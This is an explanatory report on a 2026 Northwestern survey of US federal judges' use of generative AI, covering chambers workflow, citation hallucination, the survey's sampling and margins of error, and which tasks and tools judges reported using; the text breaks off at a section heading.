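# How US federal judges use AI: the 2026 Northwestern survey and the evidence around it

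## Federal judges, their staff and the AI tools they can use

In December 2025, a research team from Northwestern University and its partners asked 502 US federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those, 61.6% (69 judges) had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site.

The survey ran from 2 to 19 December. (LawNext gives 1 December as the start, but the researchers only sent the judges an advance notice that day.) *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), written for the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research organisation, presents the results. Xavier Rodriguez, one of its five authors, is a federal judge in Texas. *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (Paul, Weiss, 2026), a notice from a law firm whose associate helped to lead the project, gives the release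 date as 30 March 2026. Press coverage included Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* and, in early April, the Washington Post's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), which brought the figures to a much wider audience.

The tools are generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. Most run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

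### Four kinds of federal judge

The researchers surveyed four kinds of judge, whose work and job security differ considerably. The duties and terms below come from U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*, and the numbers come from Jaitley and colleagues' count of judges in active service in August 2025.

| Judge | What they decide | Who appoints them, and for how long | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
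| Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy cases only | A majority of the circuit's court of appeals judges; renewable 14-year terms | 319 |
| Magistrate | Warrants, bail, minor offences and many pretrial motions; civil trials if all parties consent | A majority of the court's district judges; renewable eight-year terms | 612 |
| District | Civil and criminal cases, including trials and sentencing | The President, with Senate confirmation; for life | 630 |
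| Court of appeals | Appeals from district courts and federal agencies, usually in panels of three | The President, with Senate confirmation; for life | 177 |

The district figure includes a few judges of the territorial courts in Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands, who serve ten-year terms. The survey did not include Supreme Court justices.

Only Congress can remove a life-tenured judge, by impeachment. Bankruptcy and magistrate judges are appointed by other judges. Bankruptcy judges hold more hearings than district judges, and the hearings move faster, so their staff prepare more material in less time. Court of appeals judges mostly work from a lower court's written record and decide whether that court applied the law correctly.

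### One motion, from filing to order

A judge's office and staff are called chambers. Besides the judge, chambers usually include assistants, sometimes interns, and above all law clerks. Law clerks are lawyers, often recent graduates, who research and draft for the judge. No statute defines their duties, and judges use them in very different ways. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' own research and education agency, describes the usual pattern. It predates ChatGPT, so it gives a good account of the work as done without generative AI.

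Suppose an employee sues for age discrimination and the employer moves for summary judgment. The employer is asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Motions are important in federal court because fewer than 2% of civil cases reach trial.

The employer's lawyers electronically file the motion and their legal arguments, and the employee's lawyers file a response. Both sides attach evidence, which can include volumes of deposition transcripts (sworn testimony from before trial). The clerk of court, who is an administrator and not one of the judge's law clerks, records the filings on the docket (the official register of the case) and sends them to the judge. Rodriguez told Wu that at this point in a hypothetical case like this, he would upload everything to an AI tool and ask it to pick out statements that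 appear discriminatory. He also has AI build a chronology of a case, a job he said would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour.

A law clerk then researches the law, checking whether the citations in the lawyers' briefs are accurate and the cases relevant, and searching for anything both sides missed. The clerk has to distinguish rulings that bind the judge from those that are merely persuasive. The clerk also runs the important cases through a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a decision. The two standard citators are Shepard's, on LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. A judge can give parts of this work to an AI tool, for example by asking it for the controlling cases on a point or whether the law supports a party's argument. LexisNexis and Westlaw now offer their own AI research tools, so clerks can come across generative AI in databases they already use.

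Clerks usually put what they find into a memo. A trial court memo ends with a recommendation on how the judge should rule, according to *The Trial Court Bench Memorandum* (Skinnion, 2019), a Georgetown Law handout. Some judges ask for memos only on certain motions, and some do not want their clerks' views on the outcome at all. Still, many judges already read recommendations that someone else wrote, and an AI summary or memo would fit easily into that practice. But a law clerk, unlike an AI tool, works under a code of conduct, and the judge can ask why a case is in the memo and get an answer from the person who read it.

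The judge may rule on the written filings alone or hear the lawyers argue first. Before a hearing, AI can suggest questions for the lawyers or identify weak points in a party's case, and Rodriguez uses it for both. The judge then makes the decision, which cannot be left to a clerk because, as one judge quoted by the Center put it, "it was I who took the oath of office." Wu found no court or vendor proposing that software take over the judge's role.

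Unless the judge has announced the ruling in court, someone in chambers normally has to draft it. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers Effective Writing Tips for the Judicial Interns and Law Clerks* (2025) describes a process in which the clerk outlines the ruling, the judge comments and the clerk then writes it. Clerks often start from an old order in a similar case, and the Center warns that they commonly forget to change everything that needs changing. An AI draft carries the same risk of leftover text and, unlike an old order, may also include content that was never true of any case.

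The last step in preparing a draft is checking it, which is also the most important step for catching AI errors. The clerk confirms names, volume and page numbers, makes sure that each case supports the point it is cited for, compares quotations word for word, and checks facts against the original transcripts instead of the briefs. The Center recommends that a clerk who did not write the draft do this. The check should catch an invented case, because the clerk will not find it when looking it up, but it might miss a subtly wrong description of a real case. Once the judge has signed the order, the clerk of court enters it on the docket and notifies the lawyers.

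A district judge sometimes refers the motion to a magistrate judge, who can decide procedural disputes outright but normally submits findings and a recommendation on a motion like this one. Any AI error in that recommendation then reaches the district judge under the magistrate judge's name.

### Why a language model can invent a case

A language model writes by computing a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, during which developers adjust billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting how existing text continues. Further training enables the model to answer questions, but the basic process does not involve looking anything up.

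Language models can easily invent legal citations because the format is so regular. For example, *United States v. Raddatz*, 447 U.S. 667 (1980) is a Supreme Court decision on magistrate judges' recommendations. The citation gives the parties, volume 447 of the Court's official reports, page 667 and the year. A model whose training text contained that citation many times will probably reproduce it correctly. An obscure district court ruling may appear in the training text once or not at all, but the model can still combine plausible party names, a volume and a page into a citation that looks real and refers to no case. False output that an AI tool presents as fact is called a hallucination, and it can include invented quotations or witnesses. Developers can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by training a model to decline when it lacks an answer.

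One judge in the Northwestern survey described a law clerk who had finished a memo and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the example doesn't show how often any particular product makes up cases.

With retrieval, the system first searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question. It then adds passages from them to the model's input, along with the question, and the model writes its answer from that material, usually with links. The model can therefore copy a real citation from its input, and the reader can click through to the source.

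That helps most with invented cases and less with other errors. The search can miss the controlling decision or return one that a later court has overruled. The model can also misread the retrieved documents or add something from its training that they don't support. Jaitley and colleagues likewise say that vendors with access to case law can reduce fake citations, but that errors such as a wrong summary of a case's holding (the legal point it decided) are harder to eliminate. In a 2024 study that Wu cites, Stanford University researchers found mistakes in the answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries to two vendors' legal tools. A link therefore shows that a case exists, but the reader has to open the case to check whether it supports the sentence next to the link.

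### General-purpose and legal-specific tools

The researchers asked about twelve named products, which they sorted into two classes. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* lists the products and most of their makers.

- General-purpose tools are chatbots for any subject: ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) and Perplexity.
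- Legal-specific tools are products for legal work, usually with a database of law behind them: CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research features (both Thomson Reuters), Protégé or Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis), Vincent AI (vLex), Harvey and Legora.

Both general-purpose chatbots and legal-specific tools can search for sources, though the chatbots mostly search the open web. One judge reported that a law clerk uses only AI that cites its sources, and gave Gemini as the example. The legal-specific tools have better material because they can search full collections of court decisions with citators attached.

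Confidentiality is the other practical difference. Chambers handle sealed filings and unreleased drafts, and whatever a user types into an outside chatbot goes to the company that runs it. One judge in the survey allows AI only within Westlaw or Lexis, to keep court documents from reaching the general public.

The AI tools a judge can use also depend on what the courts supply. The Washington Post (2026) names LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters as providers of AI tools to the federal judiciary, but access was uneven in December 2025. One respondent's district was still waiting for any approved tool while a pilot ran elsewhere. Another respondent was the only person in chambers with official access. A third wanted to use the AI features on Lexis or Westlaw, trusting them to find real cases, but did not yet have permission. Some of the judges who reported no use may therefore have lacked the tools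 they would have chosen, although free chatbots were available to anyone with a browser.

### When the error is the judge's

A lawyer's brief is a request to the court, so the court and the other side can respond to a mistake in it before it affects anybody's rights. If the brief cites a case that does not exist, the other side has every reason to point this out, the judge's law clerk is supposed to look the case up, and the judge can penalise the lawyer.

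An order states what the court is doing and what the parties must do as a result. They have to obey it unless a court changes or suspends it. The losing side can ask the judge to reconsider, or appeal where the rules allow, at its own expense. It also has to tell the judge deciding its case that the judge made a mistake. Lawyers did this in 2025 after AI errors appeared in rulings by two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate.

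Judges who use AI also risk their own standing. One survey respondent quoted by LawNext would seriously consider resigning after publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, said in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) that AI could add a great deal to the courts' work but could also undermine public confidence in them, which she said was at a historic low.

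A judge's order can affect other cases. A published court of appeals decision binds the district courts in its circuit. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but they may cite it as persuasive, and legal publishers add such rulings to their databases. A careful reader will quickly discover that a case invented by a chatbot is not on Westlaw, but a false statement of law in a judge's published opinion appears there under a genuine citation, where an AI research tool can find it and quote it accurately.

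## How the survey was done and what "over 60%" means

The 61.6% figure counts every respondent who reported using any of the twelve listed tools, however rarely. It includes both a judge who tried ChatGPT once and one who works in CoCounsel every morning. The 112 respondents make up 6.4% of active federal judges, so the figure describes the whole judiciary only if the judges who answered resemble those who didn't.

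### Who carried out the survey

Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology programmes at Northwestern's law school, and V.S. Subrahmanian, a Northwestern computer scientist, led the research. Their co-authors were undergraduate Anika Jaitley, law student Siyu Tao and Judge Rodriguez. The New York City Bar Association took part through a subcommittee on AI in the judiciary. Rodriguez is a member of the subcommittee, and its co-chair, Harut Minasian, is the associate whom Paul, Weiss credits with co-leading the survey. Two Northwestern research groups supported the work.

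Rodriguez uses AI in his own chambers and speaks about it publicly, so readers may wonder how much he influenced the result. He could not tell which judge gave which answer, because only the Northwestern researchers had access to the survey software and raw answers. They gave him and the Bar Association's members combined figures and individual answers with identifying details removed. The survey's welcome page named Linna, Subrahmanian and the Bar Association but not Rodriguez, so judges did not see a colleague's name there when deciding whether to continue. As a co-author, he may still have influenced the choice of questions and the interpretation of the answers.

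Linna and Subrahmanian also have a smaller stake in the findings. Northwestern University says they run AI training and workshops for judges, and one of their conclusions is that judges need more training. This stake has little bearing on the usage figures.

### From 1,738 judges to 502

No definitive list of federal judges exists, so the researchers compiled their own. They took bankruptcy judges from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and checked the names against court websites. For magistrate judges, they used the *Almanac of the Federal Judiciary*, a commercial directory, and removed anyone no longer in active service. They took district and appeals judges from the Federal Judicial Center's biographical directory, leaving out those who had died, resigned or retired. They added territorial judges by hand.

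They also removed judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which judges can keep hearing cases, so the survey leaves out a group of older judges who still issue rulings. The researchers excluded the Supreme Court and the Court of International Trade because a sample from such a small court would have meant little. They also excluded other specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.

That gave them 1,738 judges. They had to collect email addresses one by one and decided they could manage about 500, or 29% of the list. They randomly drew 29% of each of the four kinds of judge, a method called stratified random sampling, so that each group's share of the sample would match its share of the list. A single draw from the whole list might have included very few appeals judges by chance.

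The researchers gave every judge a random number between 0 and 1, with 15 decimal places. Within each group, they selected the judges with the highest numbers until they had enough. One selected judge turned out to have left the bench, so the judge with the next highest number took that place.

Random selection prevents researchers from favouring judges known for their interest in AI, and prevents enthusiasts from volunteering. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* quotes Linna, who believes this is the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample. Some surveys of judges on other subjects have not used one. For a 2025 article on tensions within the judiciary, the New York Times contacted more than 400 federal judges, including every judge in any district that had handled a challenge to a major part of President Trump's agenda.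 The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, objected that this sample was neither random nor representative. More replies would not have fixed that, because the newspaper had chosen many of the judges based on their courts' cases.

### From 502 judges to 112 answers

The researchers sent an advance notice on 1 December because earlier research suggests that such notices bring in more replies. They sent the survey about 24 hours later, followed by reminders after one week, after two weeks, and on the day before the survey closed on 19 December.

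The questionnaire was supposed to take about five minutes. It began by asking how often the judge used each of the twelve tools "in your work as a judge", with the choices daily, weekly, monthly, rarely and never. The headline figure of "over 60%" comes from this question. Later questions covered tasks, staff, training, chambers policy, private use of AI and the judge's general outlook, and judges could add comments.

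Northwestern's research ethics board approved the survey, and the researchers promised to publish nothing that would identify a judge. In the comments they printed, they replaced revealing details with general words in brackets. The survey was confidential but not anonymous, because its final part required an email address, which the researchers wanted for quality control, such as catching anyone who answered twice.

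That email field caused a technical fault in eight otherwise complete questionnaires, which the researchers recovered by hand. Another 100 questionnaires arrived without problems. The other four of the 112 replies were emails from judges who said only that they did not use AI in their work, and the researchers counted them under "never". Without those four, the headline figure would be 69 out of 108, or 63.9%.

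| Judge | Replied | Selected | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 | 92 | 33.7% |
| District | 43 | 182 | 23.6% |
| Magistrate | 32 | 177 | 18.1% |
| Court of appeals | 6 | 51 | 11.8% |
| All four | 112 | 502 | 22.3% |

In their discussion of limitations, Jaitley and colleagues swap two of these response rates, giving 23.6% for magistrate judges and 18.1% for district judges. The table above has the correct rates, 18.1% for magistrate judges (32 of 177) and 23.6% for district judges (43 of 182). They also write that they "surveyed" 6.44% of the judges on their list, but that is the share that answered, and they surveyed 28.9%. Neither error affects a result. The recommended citation still lists the article as forthcoming in 2026 and leaves the page number blank, so the final journal version does not seem to be out and may still correct them.

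### How often the 69 judges use AI

The researchers grouped judges by how often they used their most-used AI tool. A judge who used Westlaw's AI weekly and ChatGPT rarely counted as "weekly". The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Most frequent use of any listed tool | Judges | Share | Share using AI at least this often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Weekly | 19 | 17.0% | 22.3% |
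| Monthly | 22 | 19.6% | 42.0% |
| Rarely | 22 | 19.6% | 61.6% |
| Never | 43 | 38.4% | |

Jaitley and colleagues give 22.4% for daily and weekly use together, because they added two rounded figures. The 25 judges are 22.3% of 112.

Nearly a third of the judges counted in the "over 60%" figure chose "rarely". Only 42% of respondents use AI at least once a month, and the other 58% use it rarely or never. Jaitley and colleagues similarly describe adoption as "broad but infrequent".

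The question also didn't specify a time period, so "rarely" could describe a judge who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up on it, or one who uses Westlaw's AI a few times a year. Wu handled this well by writing that the judges had used a tool "at least once".

News outlets differed more over whom the figure describes. Bloomberg Government reported that over 60% "of federal judges" had used AI at least once in their judicial work, which applies a result from 112 judges to the whole judiciary. The ABA Journal applied the figure only to judges who responded, and Axios still gave the number of judges beside the percentage in July 2026.

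Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* made a different mistake with the figure for the most common task. It reported that 30% "among the judges who use the software" mostly use it for legal research. The 30% is a share of all 110 judges who answered the question, including those who don't use AI, so the share among users is much higher.

### Fifteen judges who gave both answers

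Two questions after the list of tools, the researchers asked what judges used AI for and included the option "I don't use AI in my work". Of the 110 judges who answered, 56 (50.9%) chose that option and the other 54 (49.1%) reported some use. AI users are therefore a clear majority of respondents on the question about tools, but just under half on this one.

The gap comes from 15 judges who had already reported using at least one of the listed tools. Seven had said "rarely", five "monthly" and three "weekly". Jaitley and colleagues point this out and suggest that the judges either made an oversight or use AI so little that they don't think of themselves as users.

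Low use plausibly explains the seven and perhaps the five, but it is a less convincing explanation for the three who use a tool every week. They may use an AI feature inside Westlaw and think of it simply as Westlaw, in which case the 61.6% is right and the 49% too low. Or they may have missed the words "in your work as a judge" in the first question and reported what they do at home, in which case the 49% is right and the 61.6% too high. We can't tell which from the published answers.

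The 49% figure is also questionable because it counts as users at least two judges who reported no use of AI on cases. One ticked "other" as a use, then explained that this meant trying out ChatGPT to learn how the technology works, not using it on the job. Another had used ChatGPT only to draft an outline for a lawyers' training course. Both count as users on this question because they did not tick the box for non-users. It is debatable whether preparing a talk is part of a judge's work, but most people who read that judges use AI in their judicial work will think of cases.

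The 61.6% figure is probably the better measure of whether judges have ever used one of these products on the job, because people remember things when they see a list of names that they don't when asked generally about "AI". But more than a fifth of those 69 judges also said they don't use AI, which matters if the figure is quoted as proof that most judges do.

### AI without a definition

The researchers deliberately did not define AI, relying instead on the list of tools and on open-ended questions. They acknowledge that some judges may have counted spellcheck or text prediction, while others may have left out AI features built into research software. One respondent assumed the researchers meant generative AI and asked in their response whether text prediction would count.

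This matters less for the headline figure than for the later questions, because judges can say how often they use ChatGPT without having to define AI. But several of the listed products are built into other software. Google, for example, shows answers written by Gemini above its ordinary search results. One judge described doing an occasional Google search and looking at Gemini "when it pops up". Two judges with that same habit could reasonably give different answers about how often they use Gemini, one choosing "rarely" and the other "never".

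The list also had gaps. One judge uses Speechify, which reads text aloud and takes dictation, every week. The headline figure covers only the twelve listed tools, so a judge who used only Speechify would be counted under "never". Few judges can have been in that position, since the question about other tools got only four replies, one of which was the query about text prediction.

The first question also asked about the judge's own use. A judge who never uses AI but whose law clerks rely on it every day would correctly answer "never", so the 38.4% is not the share of chambers without AI.

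### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfectly random sample can contain a few too many AI users by chance. The margin of error measures how far off chance alone is likely to put the result. Jaitley and colleagues give it as plus or minus 9.0 percentage points for a question on which respondents split 50–50, the case in which the margin is widest. They do not print an interval for the headline figure, but it can be calculated by the same method:

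1.96 × √(0.616 × 0.384 ÷ 112) × √((1,738 − 112) ÷ (1,738 − 1)) = 0.087

The first square root is the typical size of the chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Multiplying it by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true value in 95% of samples. The second square root is the finite-population correction, which reduces the margin because the 112 judges are a noticeable part of the 1,738. Here the reduction is only about 3%.

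The margin of error is 8.7 points either way, so the interval runs from about 53% to 70%. At face value, a majority of active federal judges have used at least one of the tools, though that majority may be narrow. The same calculation gives about 15% to 30% for daily or weekly use. For the 49.1% who reported a use on the later question, it gives about 40% to 58%, so the true share could be a majority or a minority.

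The researchers drew 502 of the 1,738 judges at random, and 112 of those chose to answer. The 112 are therefore not quite a random sample of the 1,738, though all of these intervals treat them as one. If all 502 had answered, the margin would have been only about 3.6 points, and there would have been no missing answers that might have differed from the rest.

### Six appeals judges

Bankruptcy judges make up 18% of the judges on the list but 28% of the respondents. Appeals judges make up 10% of the list but 5% of the respondents. If the four kinds of judge use AI at different rates, this imbalance distorts the overall figure. Researchers usually correct for this by weighting each group's answers to match its share of the list.

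Jaitley and colleagues report that 35.5% of bankruptcy judges, 37.5% of magistrate judges and 46.5% of district judges never use AI tools. These percentages correspond to 11, 12 and 20 judges, or 43 in total. The total for all four groups is also 43, so none of the six appeals judges can have answered "never".

| Judge | Reported use | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 20 of 31 | 64.5% | 48–81% |
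| Magistrate | 20 of 32 | 62.5% | 46–79% |
| District | 23 of 43 | 53.5% | 39–68% |
| Court of appeals | 6 of 6 | 100% | Too few judges |

The shares, intervals and weighted figures are calculated from the article's numbers and do not appear in the article itself. Multiplying each group's share of AI users by its number of judges gives about 206 users among the 319 bankruptcy judges, 383 among the 612 magistrate judges, 337 among the 630 district judges and all 177 appeals judges. The total is about 1,102 of 1,738 judges, or 63.4%.

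The weighted figure is slightly higher than the published one, but it shouldn't be preferred, because calculating it requires assuming that every appeals judge in the country uses AI because six said they did. Even if only 70% of appeals judges used AI, six chosen at random would all be users about 12% of the time. Jaitley and colleagues call the appeals results anecdotal.

Without the six, 63 of the remaining 106 judges reported using AI, or 59.4%. Weighting the other three groups by their true size gives 59.3%, so the large number of replies from bankruptcy judges makes almost no difference. The best single figure for bankruptcy, magistrate and district judges is therefore about 59%, and the overall figure is above 60% only because it includes the six.

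The differences between the other groups are also less certain than they look. The rate for bankruptcy judges is 11 points higher than for district judges, but the two intervals mostly overlap, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

### The 390 judges who did not answer

More than three-quarters of the 502 selected judges did not reply. The share of all 502 who use AI would be about 14% (69 judges) if none of the nonrespondents used it, and about 91% (459 judges) if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the judges who did not reply.

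If fewer than 46.7% of the 390 judges who did not respond have used AI, users are a minority of the full sample of 502. Half of the sample is 251, and 69 respondents have used AI, so 182 of the nonrespondents would also have to be users to reach half.

The same threshold can be expressed as a difference in response rates. If there were 251 users and 251 non-users, 27.5% of the users and 17.1% of the non-users would have replied. Users would therefore be a minority if they were more than 1.6 times as likely to reply as non-users. A difference that large is plausible, since bankruptcy judges were almost 1.9 times as likely to reply as magistrate judges, though both groups got the same invitation and reminders. If users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, the true share of users would be about 45%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 76%.

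Non-response could move the headline figure by much more than the nine points given in the press coverage, though none of this shows that the figure is wrong.

Jaitley and colleagues discuss how non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, could have affected the result in either direction. Here it would come mostly from judges selecting themselves. Judges who use AI may have been more interested in a survey about it, which would make 61.6% too high. The welcome page stated the subject, so judges with no interest could leave before the first question. The four judges who emailed instead of filling in the form are consistent with this explanation. They had no AI use to report and evidently saw no reason to answer the questions, and others like them may not have written at all.

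But judges who use AI may also have preferred not to disclose it, which would make the figure too low. Judges with strong opinions on either side may have been more likely to respond than indifferent ones, in which case the errors could partly cancel out. Only about 15% of respondents described their outlook as neutral, though most of the others called themselves only "somewhat" optimistic or concerned, so the survey did not attract only judges with strong opinions.

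A rough check would have been to compare judges who answered straight away with those who answered after the last reminder, since late repliers may resemble people who never reply. Jaitley and colleagues report no such comparison. They conclude that the effect of these biases is difficult to determine without further studies and data. That seems right, although interest in the subject seems to have had the larger effect, and if so the true share is somewhat below 61.6%.

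### Whether judges answered candidly

Judges who replied may have adjusted their answers to look better (social desirability bias). Jaitley and colleagues think this could have led judges to understate or overstate their AI use, since a judge might want to be seen as protecting tradition or as modernizing the courts.

In December 2025, it was probably safer for a judge to report not using AI. The errors in the rulings of Judges Neals and Wingate were already public, and several respondents mentioned such incidents in their comments. One wrote that the incidents had put a stop to any further exploration of AI "at this time". A judge who had pasted a brief into ChatGPT therefore had some reason to tick "never", particularly since the form had a field for an email address at the end. Respondents were promised confidentiality, which probably reassured some judges more than others.

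There is less sign that judges exaggerated their use of AI. A judge who wanted to seem up to date might have claimed to use Harvey or Legora, two well-known legal AI products, but nobody reported using either. If some judges were reluctant to admit using AI, that lowered the figure, while interest in the subject probably raised it. The survey provides no way to measure either effect.

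## What judges said they use AI for

The judges who use AI in their work mostly use it to research law and review documents. Very few said they use it to write rulings. The researchers listed 14 tasks, plus "other" and "I don't use AI in my work", and judges could tick all that applied. The table converts the percentages reported by Jaitley and colleagues and in LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) into numbers of judges.

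| Task | Judges | Share of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents, such as searching them or asking questions about them | 17 | 15.5% |
| Other | 15 | 13.6% |
| Summarising text or audio | 8 | 7.3% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases (letters, emails, articles) | 8 | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines or chronologies | 6 | 5.5% |
| Editing documents not filed in cases | 5 | 4.5% |
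| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases (orders, opinions, jury instructions) | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |
| No use of AI at work | 56 | 50.9% |

The other four tasks (analysing text or audio, transcribing it, preparing questions for a hearing, and managing case files) each drew less than 10%.

Of the 54 judges who reported any use of AI, 33 (61%) use it for legal research and 17 (31%) use it to review documents. Twenty-eight selected a single task, and only nine selected four or more.

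Many judges seem to mean something modest by "legal research." One uses AI "like a treatise" before starting the actual research. Another uses it only for broad, open-ended questions, hoping it will point to the right precedents. One chambers uses AI for background on subjects such as controlled substances or investigative techniques, but never for specific citations. Another judge asks AI only about side issues but said the law clerks sometimes use it for deeper research.

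Some of the 15 "other" answers describe tasks already on the list, such as summarising large documents, so a few figures in the table may be slightly low. Others have little to do with cases. For example, one judge asked Copilot for historical resources on a small country before a talk by one of its jurists. Another judge named WestCheck, a Westlaw citation checker that is much older than generative AI.

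### Writing rulings and making decisions

Two judges said they use AI to draft documents filed in cases, and three said they use it to edit them. Some of these answers may be about jury instructions rather than rulings, because the survey option covered both. Sampling error alone means the true share of judges who draft filed documents with AI could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 6%. More judges said they use it on letters, emails and articles, where a mistake does less harm.

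The low figure for rulings leaves out anything that law clerks draft with AI, and clerks produce many of the first drafts.

The researchers also grouped the tasks into broader categories. The "decision making" category reached 10.9%, although only 1.8% of judges make decisions with AI, because it combines making decisions (two judges), informing decisions (five) and preparing questions for a hearing or other proceeding. Since 10.9% of 110 is 12, at least five judges must have ticked the option about questions, which does not mean letting AI decide the case.

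The category totals may also count some judges more than once. The total for "Draft and edit documents" is 18 judges (16.4%), which equals the sum of the four drafting and editing rows in the table (8 + 5 + 3 + 2). Either no judge selected more than one of those tasks, which would be odd, or the researchers counted judges once for each task they selected. If they did the same for decision making, that category could include fewer than 12 judges.

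It is unclear what the two judges who ticked "make decisions" meant. The researchers asked no follow-up question, and none of the published comments describes an AI tool deciding anything. "Inform decisions" is also vague. At least 28 of the 33 judges who do legal research with AI did not tick it, even though the purpose of legal research is to inform decisions.

That weakens two readings of the results. The researchers never asked judges whether AI affects their rulings, though Bloomberg Government reported that the vast majority "said their use of AI doesn't touch their rulings". Chaney, Doherty and Krieger, writing for the law firm Reed Smith, see judges drawing a "bright line" between using AI to find information and using it to exercise judgment. Several judges would agree, including one who allows clerks to research with AI but wrote that "we make the decision". But the cases a research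 tool finds or misses can influence a ruling before the judge exercises any judgment.

### Westlaw first, ChatGPT second

All 112 respondents count in the figures for individual tools.

| Tool | Type | Any use | Daily or weekly | Monthly | Rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research | Legal-specific | 43 (38.4%) | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 32 (28.6%) | 5 | 8 | 19 |
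| CoCounsel | Legal-specific | 23 (20.5%) | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Copilot | General-purpose | 17 (15.2%) | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 17 (15.2%) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | Legal-specific | 9 (8.0%) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1 (0.9%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five judges had used Grok, three Perplexity and one Vincent AI.

ChatGPT is not far behind Westlaw's AI tool in the number of judges who have tried it, but its users tend to use it less often. Nineteen of the 32 ChatGPT users chose "rarely", compared with 15 of Westlaw's 43 and six of CoCounsel's 23. All six judges who use any AI tool daily use Westlaw's.

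According to LawNext's combined figures, 5.4% of judges reported using legal-specific tools daily and 9.8% weekly, compared with 0.9% and 9.8% for general-purpose tools. (Jaitley and colleagues say legal tools also lead in weekly use, which doesn't fit the two equal percentages.) That makes 17 judges who use a legal-specific tool at least weekly and 12 who use a general-purpose one. Only 25 judges use any tool that often, so four must use both kinds, 13 only the legal kind, and eight, about a third of the 25, only a general-purpose chatbot.

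Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges prefer legal tools because they know the vendors and think the products more reliable. Some comments support this. One judge compared legal AI to the arrival of Westlaw, when lawyers still did research in books, and was wary of programs not designed for lawyers and judges.

Access could also explain much of the pattern. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) say judges generally have three choices: avoid the most advanced general-purpose models, try them through a personal account on consumer terms, or use whatever AI comes with their legal research service. For a judge worried about confidentiality, the third is the easiest choice even if the product is no better. Ho and Martin think it is often worse, so the popularity of these tools is weak evidence of their accuracy.

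### What judges know about their staff

The researchers also asked judges what other people in chambers use AI for. Of 108 judges, 43 (39.8%) said their staff use it for legal research and 18 (16.7%) for reviewing documents. About 45% said nobody else in chambers uses AI, and 50.9% said they don't use it themselves. LawNext incorrectly wrote that judges reported slightly higher use by themselves than by their staff. They did so for only two tasks, preparing questions and making decisions.

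The 39.8% is the share of judges who reported that at least one person on their staff does research with AI, not the share of law clerks who do. Because a judge may have several staff members, this figure could be higher than the one for judges' own use even if each clerk were no more likely than the judge to use AI.

The evidence on staff use is also second-hand. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss AI use by their staff than to imagine it, because until recently nobody in chambers used AI, and a judge who has heard nothing will probably assume that this is still true. The questionnaire made the problem worse by requiring an answer without offering "not sure" as an option. Two judges ticked "other" and wrote that they didn't know, but more judges who didn't know may have ticked "They don't use AI in their work". Clerks whose judge bans AI also have good reason to keep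 quiet about using it. One judge wrote that anyone caught doing so would probably lose their job.

An "other" answer could also make staff use look more serious than it was. The clerk whose AI memo cited 11 cases, ten of them fake, was only experimenting, but she is included in this part of the survey. Because of answers like this, Jaitley and colleagues ask how well judges and lawyers understand the benefits and risks of general-purpose and legal-specific tools.

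Jaitley and colleagues call AI use by judges and by their staff "highly correlated", and Bloomberg Government repeated this. Their evidence is two sets of totals, one for judges and one for staff, with research the most common use in both. Those totals would look the same if the judges who use AI had clerks who avoid it, and vice versa. Judges' and clerks' use is probably linked within each chambers, since judges set the rules for their clerks, but the published figures do not show this.

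### Bankruptcy judges use AI most often

Ten of the 31 bankruptcy judges (32.3%) use an AI tool daily or weekly, compared with seven of 32 magistrate judges (21.9%) and six of 43 district judges (14.0%). Two of the six appeals judges use one weekly. Four of the six daily users are magistrate judges.

The widest gap in AI use is between bankruptcy and district judges, but if the two groups used AI equally often, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. If the gap is real, the faster pace of bankruptcy hearings would plausibly explain it. Jaitley and colleagues do not break down tasks by type of judge, so it isn't known whether bankruptcy judges also use AI for different work.

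### AI at home and at work

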